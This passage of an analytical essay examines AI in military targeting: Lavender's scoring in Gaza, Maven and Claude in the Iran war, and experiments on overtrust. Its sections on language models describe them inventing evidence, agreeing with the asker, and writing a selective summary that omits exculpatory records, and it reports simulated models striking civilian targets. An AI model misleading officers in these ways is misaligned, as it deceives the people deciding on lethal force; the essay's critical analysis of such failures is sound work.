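The list starts with the strongest cases, so each extension adds weaker ones. If the military has already attacked the people at the top and lowers the threshold to find more, all of that day's targets come from the newly added names. A commander who remembers that the list was 95 percent accurate could be approving strikes on people who are more likely to be civilians than fighters. A sample taken early in the war would not reveal this.

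Setting the cut-off means deciding how sure the military must be before it bombs a man's home, and no fact about the software determines that decision. According to Viveros Álvarez, rules of engagement normally require positive identification, or reasonable certainty that a target is legitimate. A 41 percent chance can't meet that standard. Sylvia (2025), in *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza*, argues that with the same model, a high cut-off would reduce deaths from misidentification, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

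The demand for names came from an earlier decision to widen the category of "human target". In previous wars, Abraham's sources said, the term meant a senior commander, and officers went through a long process to establish who he was and where he lived. After 7 October the military extended it to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank, so a list that had held a few dozen names could now hold tens of thousands. In the podcast, Abraham recalls a source explaining that Gaza had a few hundred purely military sites, whereas every suspected militant had a house.

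### How long people looked at each name

Abraham reported that after the sample check, the military gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man. This check would catch the error if a man had lent his phone to his wife, but not if he had lent it to his brother.

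The Washington Post later described more varied vetting. Many analysts had to vet the recommendations of Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took between three minutes and five hours. At the start of the war, the military cut the number of pieces of intelligence from human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. The same article reports that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

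*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the Post's investigation in calling the early reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". It attributes the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. The Post's findings show that 20-second reviews were not the rule everywhere, but they also support Abraham's sources on the worst cases, so "incomplete" would be fairer. RUSI notes that procedures are believed to have differed between sectors and commanders, which could explain much of the disagreement.

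The military's fullest answer is an IDF (2024) statement, last updated in October 2026. It says that a trained analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion from Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. It also says that a person's presence in the Lavender database can't be the sole reason for treating him as a target. The statement describes the rules, while most of the sources' claims concern what soldiers did in the first weeks. The two accounts conflict directly over the sweeping approval, which the IDF's regulations would not allow. Records of who opened which file and for how long could settle the matter, but the military has not released any.

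The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If they worked in three shifts, about 100 were on duty at any time. Reviewing 37,000 names would have taken them about two hours at 20 seconds per name, less than a day at three minutes, and 77 days at five hours. A military that wanted to attack thousands of people within weeks could not have given most of them five-hour reviews.

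More time for review would not have been enough, though. As at Minab, further review adds little when it draws on the same records, so the separate intelligence from human sources mattered more than the minutes spent on review. Human Rights Watch also cites studies in which people kept trusting automated output despite contrary information. Reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, and a former senior official told the Post that "everything was treated as the same".

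### Harm from the model and harm from the rules

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for every junior operative whom Lavender marked. On several occasions it authorised killing more than 100 civilians for a senior commander. The Washington Post reports a figure of about 15 per low-level member, citing Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony. A former legal adviser to the military said the accepted ratio in 2014 had been one civilian for a high-level target.

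The IDF denies that it approves civilian deaths by category and says that commanders weigh the expected harm against the military advantage for each strike. In principle, commanders could do this and still apply a preset limit. The Israeli case stands out for the reported numbers rather than for the use of a limit. RUSI notes that the United States used one in Iraq and Afghanistan, and that an officer could exceed such a limit only with approval from above.

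An invented example helps separate the harm caused by the model's errors from the harm caused by these rules. Suppose the military bombs 1,000 homes, the score misidentifies one in ten of the targeted men, and each strike kills five bystanders on average. The strikes kill 900 militants and 5,100 civilians, made up of 100 misidentified men and 5,000 bystanders. A perfect score would have spared 100 homes and 600 civilians, or about 12 percent of the civilian deaths. If the military had kept the flawed score but limited bystander deaths to an average of one per strike, 4,000 fewer civilians would have died.

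Lowering the cut-off raises the share of civilian deaths that perfect scores would prevent. If only 41 percent of the flagged men are militants, as among the names at the end of the table above, that share is 63 percent. The model would be no worse than before, but someone would have chosen to use its weakest results.

Estimates of how many people were inside a building added another source of error. A soldier told The Washington Post that one unit had to use software to estimate occupancy for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. The soldier said the software estimated how many people were in a district by counting phones, then divided that by the number who normally lived there. A building showed green if its occupancy was 25 percent or less. The soldier objected that the method missed children without phones and people whose phones had no power. It also seems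 to have applied a district's average to single buildings. If three of four equal-sized apartment blocks are empty and the fourth is full, the average is 25 percent, and the full block shows green too.

RUSI's commentary, also by Sylvia, concludes that failures of accuracy or discrimination "must be blamed solely on human choices". That seems right for the families of correctly identified militants. No improvement to Lavender would have saved them, because the military knew the families were likely to be present.

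The argument is less convincing about the campaign as a whole, because the software affected which choices were practical. Abraham argues that the military could not have marked tens of thousands of people without AI. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, also argue that such tools do more than assist. In their view, the reported Israeli systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can displace human involvement in legally significant decisions. Commanders remain responsible for a policy of attacking every junior member at home, but without a scoring system they would have had far fewer names to apply it to.

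Supporters see the speed as a humanitarian advantage. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told the Post that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. B. defended the scoring by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is reasonable if the alternative to a score is a grieving soldier's hunch about the same man. But before the war the military would not have bombed a junior operative's home at all, and the people who lowered the cut-off were under the same strain as that soldier.

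Damage assessments after strikes could have shown how often Lavender's score was wrong. But RUSI, citing +972's reporting, says the military stopped doing them for junior militants, the group for which it relied on Lavender most.

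## Decision support and language models in the Iran war

Once a target is on a list, someone has to decide whether to strike it, when and with what. For the war with Iran, US officers did much of this work in the Maven Smart System, which at the time used Anthropic's language model Claude. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 20,000 users in 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026. The Pentagon's AI chief said in Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data.

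### What Maven shows a commander

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public description of the system. Users see a map that combines many data sources. US Central Command's version drew on 179 in 2024 and draws on more now. Image models put yellow boxes around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. When a user selects a boxed object, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user compares these options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result in the same window.

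Maven reportedly ranks the targets too. The Washington Post reported that it ordered Iranian targets by strategic importance, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, but no public account explains how the software measures importance. The ranking of weapons is easier to follow. Suppose the brigade selects the farmer's truck beside the packing shed, and a family is inside the shed:

| Option | Time to strike | Expected civilian deaths in the shed |
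|---|---|---|
| Rocket artillery | 3 minutes | 4 |
| Jet with a large bomb | 8 minutes | 3 |
| Drone with a small missile | 15 minutes | 0 |

An algorithm would put the artillery first if it sorted by time and the drone first if it sorted by harm to bystanders, and it would be working correctly in either case. But if the truck is parked for the night, speed is a poor proxy for what the commander wants. Although CSIS doesn't list expected harm among the criteria in the demonstrations, it writes that Maven brings information about civilians into the same interface. A weapons specialist and a lawyer are also supposed to look at the choice. An officer who doubts the "3 minutes" can check it, which is harder to do with a paragraph from a language model.

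### What Claude did inside Maven

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks. Its software gives Maven's users several tools that run on a language model. One works on documents that users upload, another gives assistants access to the organisation's own data and tools, and a third lets staff build new functions without writing code. Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) until 2025, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time in thousands of detections from the image models. An unnamed NGA official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision.

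Journalists disagree about whether Claude recommended targets. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) states that Claude analysed Maven's data, recommended targets and suggested what type of force to use. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), relying on Shashank Joshi of The Economist, argues that Claude did not do so directly. On this account, Maven's tools for data fusion and damage assessment are older than large language models, and Claude was a sophisticated interface that helped the other parts work together.

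The second account better fits what CSIS found in Palantir's documents, but the difference may not matter much to the officer using the system. If the officer asks the assistant what to strike first near a port, the assistant might query a ranking program and write three sentences about the top result. The language model then determines what the officer is told about a target the ranking program selected.

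### Where the strike figures come from

The figure of 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours comes from a Washington Post report of 4 March, which The News reprinted as *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). The report attributes all 1,000 to the US military, while O'Connor's similar figure also includes Israeli strikes. CSIS repeats the US-only figure and says it is ten times what was possible before Maven.

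Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 different targets within 96 hours, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. This number and the earlier figure can both be right if about half of those strikes came on the first day.

The figure of 13,500 strikes is harder to trace. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and credits a Reuters story of 20 March about the memo that made Maven a permanent Pentagon programme. The war was three weeks old by then, so the total implies about 640 strikes a day, compared with Stanley's figure of 2,000 targets in the first four days, or 500 a day. The pace may have risen, or the total may count several strikes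 on one target. It is safer to treat 13,500 as a rough total for strikes than to compare it with the 2,000 targets.

None of these figures shows how many targets AI chose. If staff do their planning in Maven, then Maven supports nearly every strike, much as email supports nearly every decision in an office. A strike supported by Maven could be on a vehicle that only an image model had detected, or on a naval base that planners had kept on file for ten years and merely opened in Maven.

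Sorting these cases afterwards may be impossible. The US military told Airwars that it could not say which of its 2024 strikes used AI, and Israeli forces have a similar problem. Reporters for the Associated Press article *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war* asked an intelligence officer about a November 2023 strike on a car in Lebanon that killed three girls and their grandmother. The officer said that AI had helped to pinpoint every target in the previous three years, and that the error could have happened at any point: old information might have marked the wrong house, or the crew might have hit the wrong vehicle.

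### The models that replaced Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude for at least the first weeks of the war, despite its dispute with Anthropic over limits on that use. In mid-March Stanley said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to start replacing the Anthropic products it was using in Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The change was complete in Maven by 10 September. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that all of the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). The Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether in early October, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

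Maven's users now have newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT, and xAI's Grok, though Michael did not say which versions. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate Pentagon portal, GenAI.mil, which offers both models along with Google's Gemini. News about that portal doesn't necessarily apply to Maven.

According to Michael, the users liked ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster" than both. User satisfaction and speed are reasonable things to want from software, but neither measures whether the answers are right, and a model that tends to agree with its users would probably do well in a survey of them. The switch also means that officers who had learned where Claude tended to go wrong now have to learn the same about two other models.

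### How a language model can mislead an officer

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, based on all the text before it. Developers train it further, partly on people's judgments of which answers are better. As a result, its answers are usually relevant and well written, but they can still mislead an officer in at least four ways.

A language model can invent evidence for a conclusion. If an officer asks why a building counts as a command post, the model may cite an intercepted call that isn't in the file, because answers to such questions normally contain reasons. *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its model for transcribing and translating speech, can make up text that nobody said, including violent rhetoric. In writing, an invented threat looks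 the same as a real one. Software can make this error easier to catch by linking every claim to a record, because the officer can open the record or find that it doesn't exist.

Models also tend to agree with the person asking, because training rewards the answers people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. Asking a model to "confirm that this truck is a launcher" can therefore produce a different answer from asking "What is this truck?" The officer may then take the answer as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats the officer's own suspicion. The fusion software made a similar error when it counted the same informant twice.

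A formula with fixed weights gives the same order every time, but a language model may rank the same ten sites differently if the officer asks about "threat" instead of "importance", or pastes the list in reverse. Staff could test for this by running the same request 20 times with the sites shuffled. If one site comes first 19 times, the ranking is stable, though it may still be wrong. If the top site changes with almost every shuffle, the ranking means very little.

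Finally, summaries can omit the uncertainty in intelligence reports, which is often expressed in phrases such as "possibly" and "single source". A model that reduces ten pages to five lines will drop most of the words, and these qualifications are easy to drop because the sentences still read well without them.

### A summary with no false sentence

Suppose the brigade's file on the farmer's truck contains five records:

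1. On Monday a drone filmed the truck carrying long tubes into the shed.
2. On Tuesday the driver told a soldier by phone that he would leave before dawn.
3. Phone records show that the soldier is the driver's brother.
4. On Wednesday a drone filmed the same truck beside a field, where two men were laying irrigation pipe.
5. An analyst notes that rocket crews in the district travel before dawn and park under cover.

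An officer asks for a short summary of the evidence on "the suspected launcher", and the model writes:

> On Monday a flatbed truck carried long tubes into the shed. On Tuesday the truck's driver told a soldier by phone that he would leave before dawn. Rocket crews in this district travel before dawn and park under cover.

Every sentence in the summary is true and sourced, but the summary leaves out records 3 and 4, and a reader would probably start looking for a weapon.

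Leaving out the sentence about pipe-laying can make a truck that the officer should leave alone look like a likely target. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that one in ten trucks that reach this stage is a launcher, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the three records in the summary are together 18 times as likely when the truck is a launcher, they raise the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the pipe-laying is 20 times as likely when the truck belongs to a farm, adding it lowers the odds to 1 to 10, or about 9 percent.

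A checker who compared each sentence of this summary with its source would pass it. To find the omission, the checker would have to read the whole file, and the summary was supposed to save that time. The model also did not clearly malfunction. The officer asked about a launcher and got the evidence for a launcher, so the omission is closer to an alignment failure than a reliability failure.

Better software could show the officer that the summary used three of five records and list the other two. It could also prompt the model every time for the best evidence that the truck is harmless. A capable model would very likely find the irrigation pipes, which a tired officer might not have looked for, so the decision could be better than one made without a language model. This second request has to be automatic because an officer who is already sure about the truck has no reason to make it.

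A model that can act as well as write needs a further safeguard, as the hypothetical agent that entered "no match found" illustrates. A sensible one is to enforce the most important limits outside the model. For example, separate software could block any target file that lacks a completed no-strike check, regardless of what the agent writes in the box.

### Experiments with targeting choices

Many experiments with language models and war concern national strategy, such as whether a government should escalate a crisis. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) is about targeting. Drinkall had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act for countries in 90 simulated crises across three regions, choosing actions from a fixed catalogue over several turns. He counted how often the models struck civilian objects and gave each action a simulated value for civilian casualties.

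All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from about 17 to 67 percent. They differed a great deal:

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average simulated casualty value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |

The average casualty value also rose during the simulations, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models might become more tolerant of harm as a violent history builds up, or the invented crises might just have got worse, in which case human players could have done the same. The study doesn't show which explanation is right because it compares the models with each other and not with officers.

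The models are now old, and nobody had adapted them for military use. Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted systems would behave. The models also acted for whole countries, with no officer between the choice and the strike. The rates are therefore weak evidence about Maven today.

The differences between models are more relevant. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal and moral risk. Michael said each model in Maven had "different attributes depending on the mission" and mentioned speed and what users liked. Tolerance for civilian harm may be another attribute, and the Pentagon could measure it by running the same scenarios on every new model before connecting it. An experiment closer to how Maven is used would give models complete target files and score them on what their summaries left out.

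### Mistranslations in Gaza

There is some evidence from a real war that errors in language software have reached target lists. The Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate intercepted calls, texts and audio messages, and could cross-check the results with its own targeting systems. One intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The confusion of "payment" with "payload" that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute describes comes from the same investigation.

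The Israeli military says a person who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations. But when an intercepted call is linked to someone's profile, the entry shows the call's time and the participants' names and numbers. An analyst has to take an extra step to hear the original audio or read the translated transcript, so a hurried analyst can see that a person has a suspicious call on file without seeing the word that made it suspicious.

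Software that confuses two words can also repeat the error in every call that contains them, and almost everyone talks about payments. Two former senior military leaders told The Washington Post that an internal audit found that some of the military's AI systems for Arabic failed to understand key slang words and phrases.

In another example from the Associated Press investigation, quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering, the system attached a spreadsheet to several people's profiles as evidence against them. The spreadsheet, titled "finals" in Arabic, was a school exam list with the names of at least 1,000 students in one area of Gaza. An officer said the profiles contained nothing else incriminating. A perfect translation of the title would not have prevented the error, which was about what kind of list it was.

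It isn't certain that a large language model made the translation error, although Khlaaf says one did. Company data showed heavy use of translation tools and OpenAI models, but not which models. The military declined to answer detailed questions about the commercial products it used, but said that its AI tools make intelligence "more accurate and more effective" and have often helped it minimise civilian casualties. The officer's account includes no error rate against which to check that claim.

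### Supporting or controlling the kill chain

The military's case for these tools starts with the information that goes unused without them. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it, which is 18 minutes of analysis in a ten-hour shift. If software halved the collection time, an analyst would have almost five more hours per shift to look for things like the irrigation pipes. Commanders could also use those hours to strike more targets, and most of the published figures from the Iran war are counts of targets struck.

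David Deptula, the retired Air Force general who doubted that civilian-harm checks would be practical in a war with China, distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". His test is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force. By that test, Maven is a supporting tool because a person orders each strike.

Khlaaf calls the separation between decision support and autonomous weapons "pretty superficial in practice", because people under pressure approve what the software recommends. That goes a little too far, since an officer can still refuse to strike the truck. But Deptula's distinction is hard to apply when the officer has read only the three-sentence summary, because nearly everything the officer knows about the strike then comes from the software. Whether that counts as decision support depends on practical matters, such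 as whether the officer can open the five records and has time to read them.

Defense One doubts that staff had time to validate each step of the targeting process in the Iran war, and takes the strike on the Minab school as a sign that Maven moves the process too fast for them to do so. CSIS, by contrast, writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its main evidence is that 20 people could do the work of 2,000, which measures productivity. Judgment could be measured by, for example, how many proposed targets turned out on inspection to be wrong, and how many of those the officers rejected.

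A defence bill in the House Armed Services Committee would, according to Hudson, extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that "support or materially influence" planning, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. The policy would then apply regardless of who is in control. It would cover the summary of the farmer's truck, even though an officer made the decision.

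## Human approval and the experiments on overtrust

Militaries that use AI in targeting usually answer their critics by saying that a person approves every strike. The protection this gives depends on how many of the machine's errors that person catches. Armed forces don't appear to publish figures on this, but several research teams have run experiments on closely related questions.

### What a check is worth

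A truthful report that a person approved every strike doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors would approve 20 wrong targets, while reviewers who catch 20 percent would approve 80.

The second team's review may not make the list any more accurate. If the team rejected one nomination in five at random, it would reject 20 of the 100 wrong targets and 180 of the 900 right ones. The list would be shorter, but 10 percent of it would still be wrong. Judging a team therefore requires both its catch rate and the rate at which it rejects right targets. If the first team rejects only 5 percent of the right targets, it approves 855 right targets and 20 wrong ones, so about 2 percent of its list is wrong.

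Catching errors takes time, and the time for each target shrinks as nominations rise. Ten reviewers who each spend eight hours a day on target files have 4,800 minutes between them:

| Nominations per day | Minutes per target | Minutes per reviewer if two people review each target |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96 | 48 |
| 200 | 24 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 5,000 | About 1 | About 0.5 |

Reported review times in Gaza ranged from 20 seconds to five hours, so both ends of the table are plausible. Suppose 10 percent of nominations are wrong, and reviewers catch 80 percent of these errors when they have 96 minutes per nomination but only 20 percent when they have five. They would miss one of five errors at 50 nominations a day, and 80 of 100 at 1,000 a day. Missed errors would rise eightyfold while nominations rose twentyfold, with the same software and staff. To keep reviews at 96 minutes, the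 military would need 200 reviewers instead of ten.

Better software helps less if reviewers become less careful as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of overtrust with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If the software gets 10 percent of 1,000 nominations wrong and reviewers catch 80 percent of the errors, 20 get through. If the software gets only 2 percent wrong but reviewers catch only 20 percent of the errors, 16 get through, compared with 4 if they still caught 80 percent.

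### An aircraft test in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on the subject, a survey of about 9,000 adults split evenly among Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of ten or seven seconds. They gave a first answer, received a recommendation from an adviser, and could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

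People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted their first answer about half the time. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, people changed their answers in almost half of the rounds where the advice contradicted them.

The researchers expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how well they understand it. They scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. With an AI adviser, the predicted chance that someone would change their answer was 20 percent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 percent for those in the middle, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. People also changed their answers more often when the task was harder, and less often if they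 had done well during practice.

On this evidence, a short introduction to AI could make an officer more likely to defer to it. But the evidence for the curve is weaker than the size of the survey suggests. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly, so the fall to 16 percent is based on few people. A changed answer is also not necessarily a sign of overtrust, since good advice should lead people to correct their mistakes. And the respondents got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 50, so they had good reason to take advice.

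### West Point cadets and comparable civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They invited 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny bonus towards the grade, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

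The design had nine conditions. Eight were the possible combinations of two kinds of adviser (AI or human), two levels of testing and two kinds of advice (right or wrong). In the ninth, respondents learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed their answer, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
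| – when the adviser was an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – when the adviser was a person | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| – when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Changed to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Changed to wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds where it was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
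| Did not change to right AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two different sets of rates for how often people changed their answers, without explaining the difference. The rates in the text are about half of those in the tables, so the text may count only some of the changes. The actual rates are therefore uncertain, but in both sets cadets changed their answers roughly 40 percent less often than civilians.

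The two rates for wrong advice, by contrast, are easy to reconcile. The first is a share of all easy rounds with AI advice. The second adjusts for differences between the groups and covers only the rounds where the advice was wrong, about half of the total. It is the better measure of overtrust because participants could follow wrong advice only in those rounds.

The paper counts cadets as following the AI's advice only if they switched to it. The 92 percent of wrong recommendations that it counts as rejected therefore includes cases where a cadet had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. If they did equally well in the easy rounds, their first answer would match the AI's wrong recommendation in 23 of every 100 cases, and they would switch from a right answer to a wrong one in another eight. Their final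 answer would then be right in 69 of every 100 cases. This is a rough estimate, because the practice rounds had no time limit.

The same definition seems to greatly inflate the figures for algorithm aversion. If half of the advice was right, the 44 percent of all rounds counted as aversion would be 88 percent of the rounds with right advice. In many of those rounds, people had presumably already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The paper concedes that its measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Its figures therefore don't support its conclusion that people reject right advice more often than they accept wrong advice.

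The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser, AI or human, was labelled as extensively tested, while the label made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the well-tested adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. How safely officers can rely on such a label depends on the testing behind it, and Directive 3000.09 does not appear to require that testing for separate targeting software.

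The study did not train anyone, although Defense One (2026) reported it as good news that cadets "can be trained to be more appropriately skeptical" of AI. The study compared two groups that differed in many ways. The cadets were all at one American academy, mostly male and better at the task, and they took the test three years after the other group, when chatbots had become common. A difference remained after the statistical model adjusted for sex, age, practice scores and AI background, but AI background had no detectable effect, which counts a little against the idea that knowing more about AI protected the cadets. Their military training, their motivation or the kind of person West Point admits may have protected them.

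### A robot's advice on simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much stronger overtrust in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In their first experiment, they reminded 135 participants that mistakes could kill children, then showed them eight greyscale images for about two-thirds of a second each. Each image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. Participants then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. After a humanlike robot gave its opinion, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

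The participants did not know that the robot agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58 percent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds, and their confidence rose. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. In a second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots slightly more than the least humanlike.

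The participants were not completely passive. If they had given way regardless of whether their first answer was right, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46 percent. Those who gave way had also been less sure of that answer.

It was reasonable for participants to listen to the robot. A person who is right 72 percent of the time has odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of their first answer. If they believe the robot is right 80 percent of the time, its disagreement counts 4 to 1 against that answer, so changing it is sensible. The participants misjudged how good the robot was, and they couldn't find out because nobody told them which of their answers had been correct. Many targeting staff are in the same position when nobody tells them what a strike actually hit.

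### Soldiers who distrusted or ignored the machine

By contrast, the largest study of military personnel found no evidence of automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, appeared in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were likely to die. This gap disappeared when participants were given more detail about the evidence.

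The study seriously challenges the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever software recommends. But it compares trust in software with trust in people, and both can be too high. Suppose officers approve 70 of 100 strikes when a human analyst recommends them and 60 of the same 100 when software recommends them. By this measure they are averse to the software, but if half of the 100 targets are wrong, they have still approved at least ten wrong ones on its recommendation. Shereshevsky himself calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

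In a smaller Australian experiment (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*), Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short videos in which a stranger approached friendly troops with, for example, a rifle or a camera. The cadets controlled a simulated gun and were allowed to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some videos carried labels like those of an image-recognition program, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the cadets' decisions, though with 81 people the study could have missed a modest effect.

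Soldiers also seem wary of moral advice from machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, one participant wrote of the robot adviser, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. This is weak evidence, because people who defer too much rarely realize it.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the participants had very different evidence. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger held a camera. Participants in the drone simulation had only a shaky memory of a symbol that had vanished. The analyst who can look at the farmer's irrigation pipes is in the cadets' position, while an officer who has only a risk score for a stranger is closer to that of the drone simulation's participants. This explanation fits all the results, but the studies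 differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### From the laboratory to a war

Brief experiments differ from targeting in ways that push the results in different directions.

| Feature | In the experiments | In targeting | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of judgment | In the aircraft and drone tests, people answered before they saw the advice. | The machine's box, score or nomination usually comes first. | Understates overtrust |
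| Share of wrong advice | About half in the aircraft and drone tests | Much lower, if the system is any good | Probably understates overtrust, since people stop looking for rare errors |
| Skill | Civilians barely beat guessing at the aircraft test. | Analysts have training in the task. | Overstates overtrust |
| Experience with the system | Ten or twelve rounds | Months or years | Unclear: users may learn its faults or stop checking |
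| Pressure | A time limit at most | Deadlines, superiors and danger to friendly troops | Probably understates overtrust |

The first row may matter most. If an officer first sees the truck inside a red box labelled "launcher", they have no earlier judgment of their own, such as that the truck is harmless, to weigh against the machine's label.

Hierarchy is also hard to reproduce in a survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, harm can follow even when the operator is unbiased. An analyst whose superiors demand more targets might doubt a score and approve the target anyway, and no test of individual judgment would detect that. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that developers' tests of AI models reveal little about how people use the models under stress, under time pressure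 and in a chain of command.

The experiments show that overtrust varies with the person, the task and the evidence on the screen, but they can't be used to determine the catch rate for any real targeting cell. A military could measure that rate by slipping files it knows to be wrong into the reviewers' queue, counting how many they reject, and removing any they approve before anyone acts on them.

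### The USS Vincennes

Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as accepting it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

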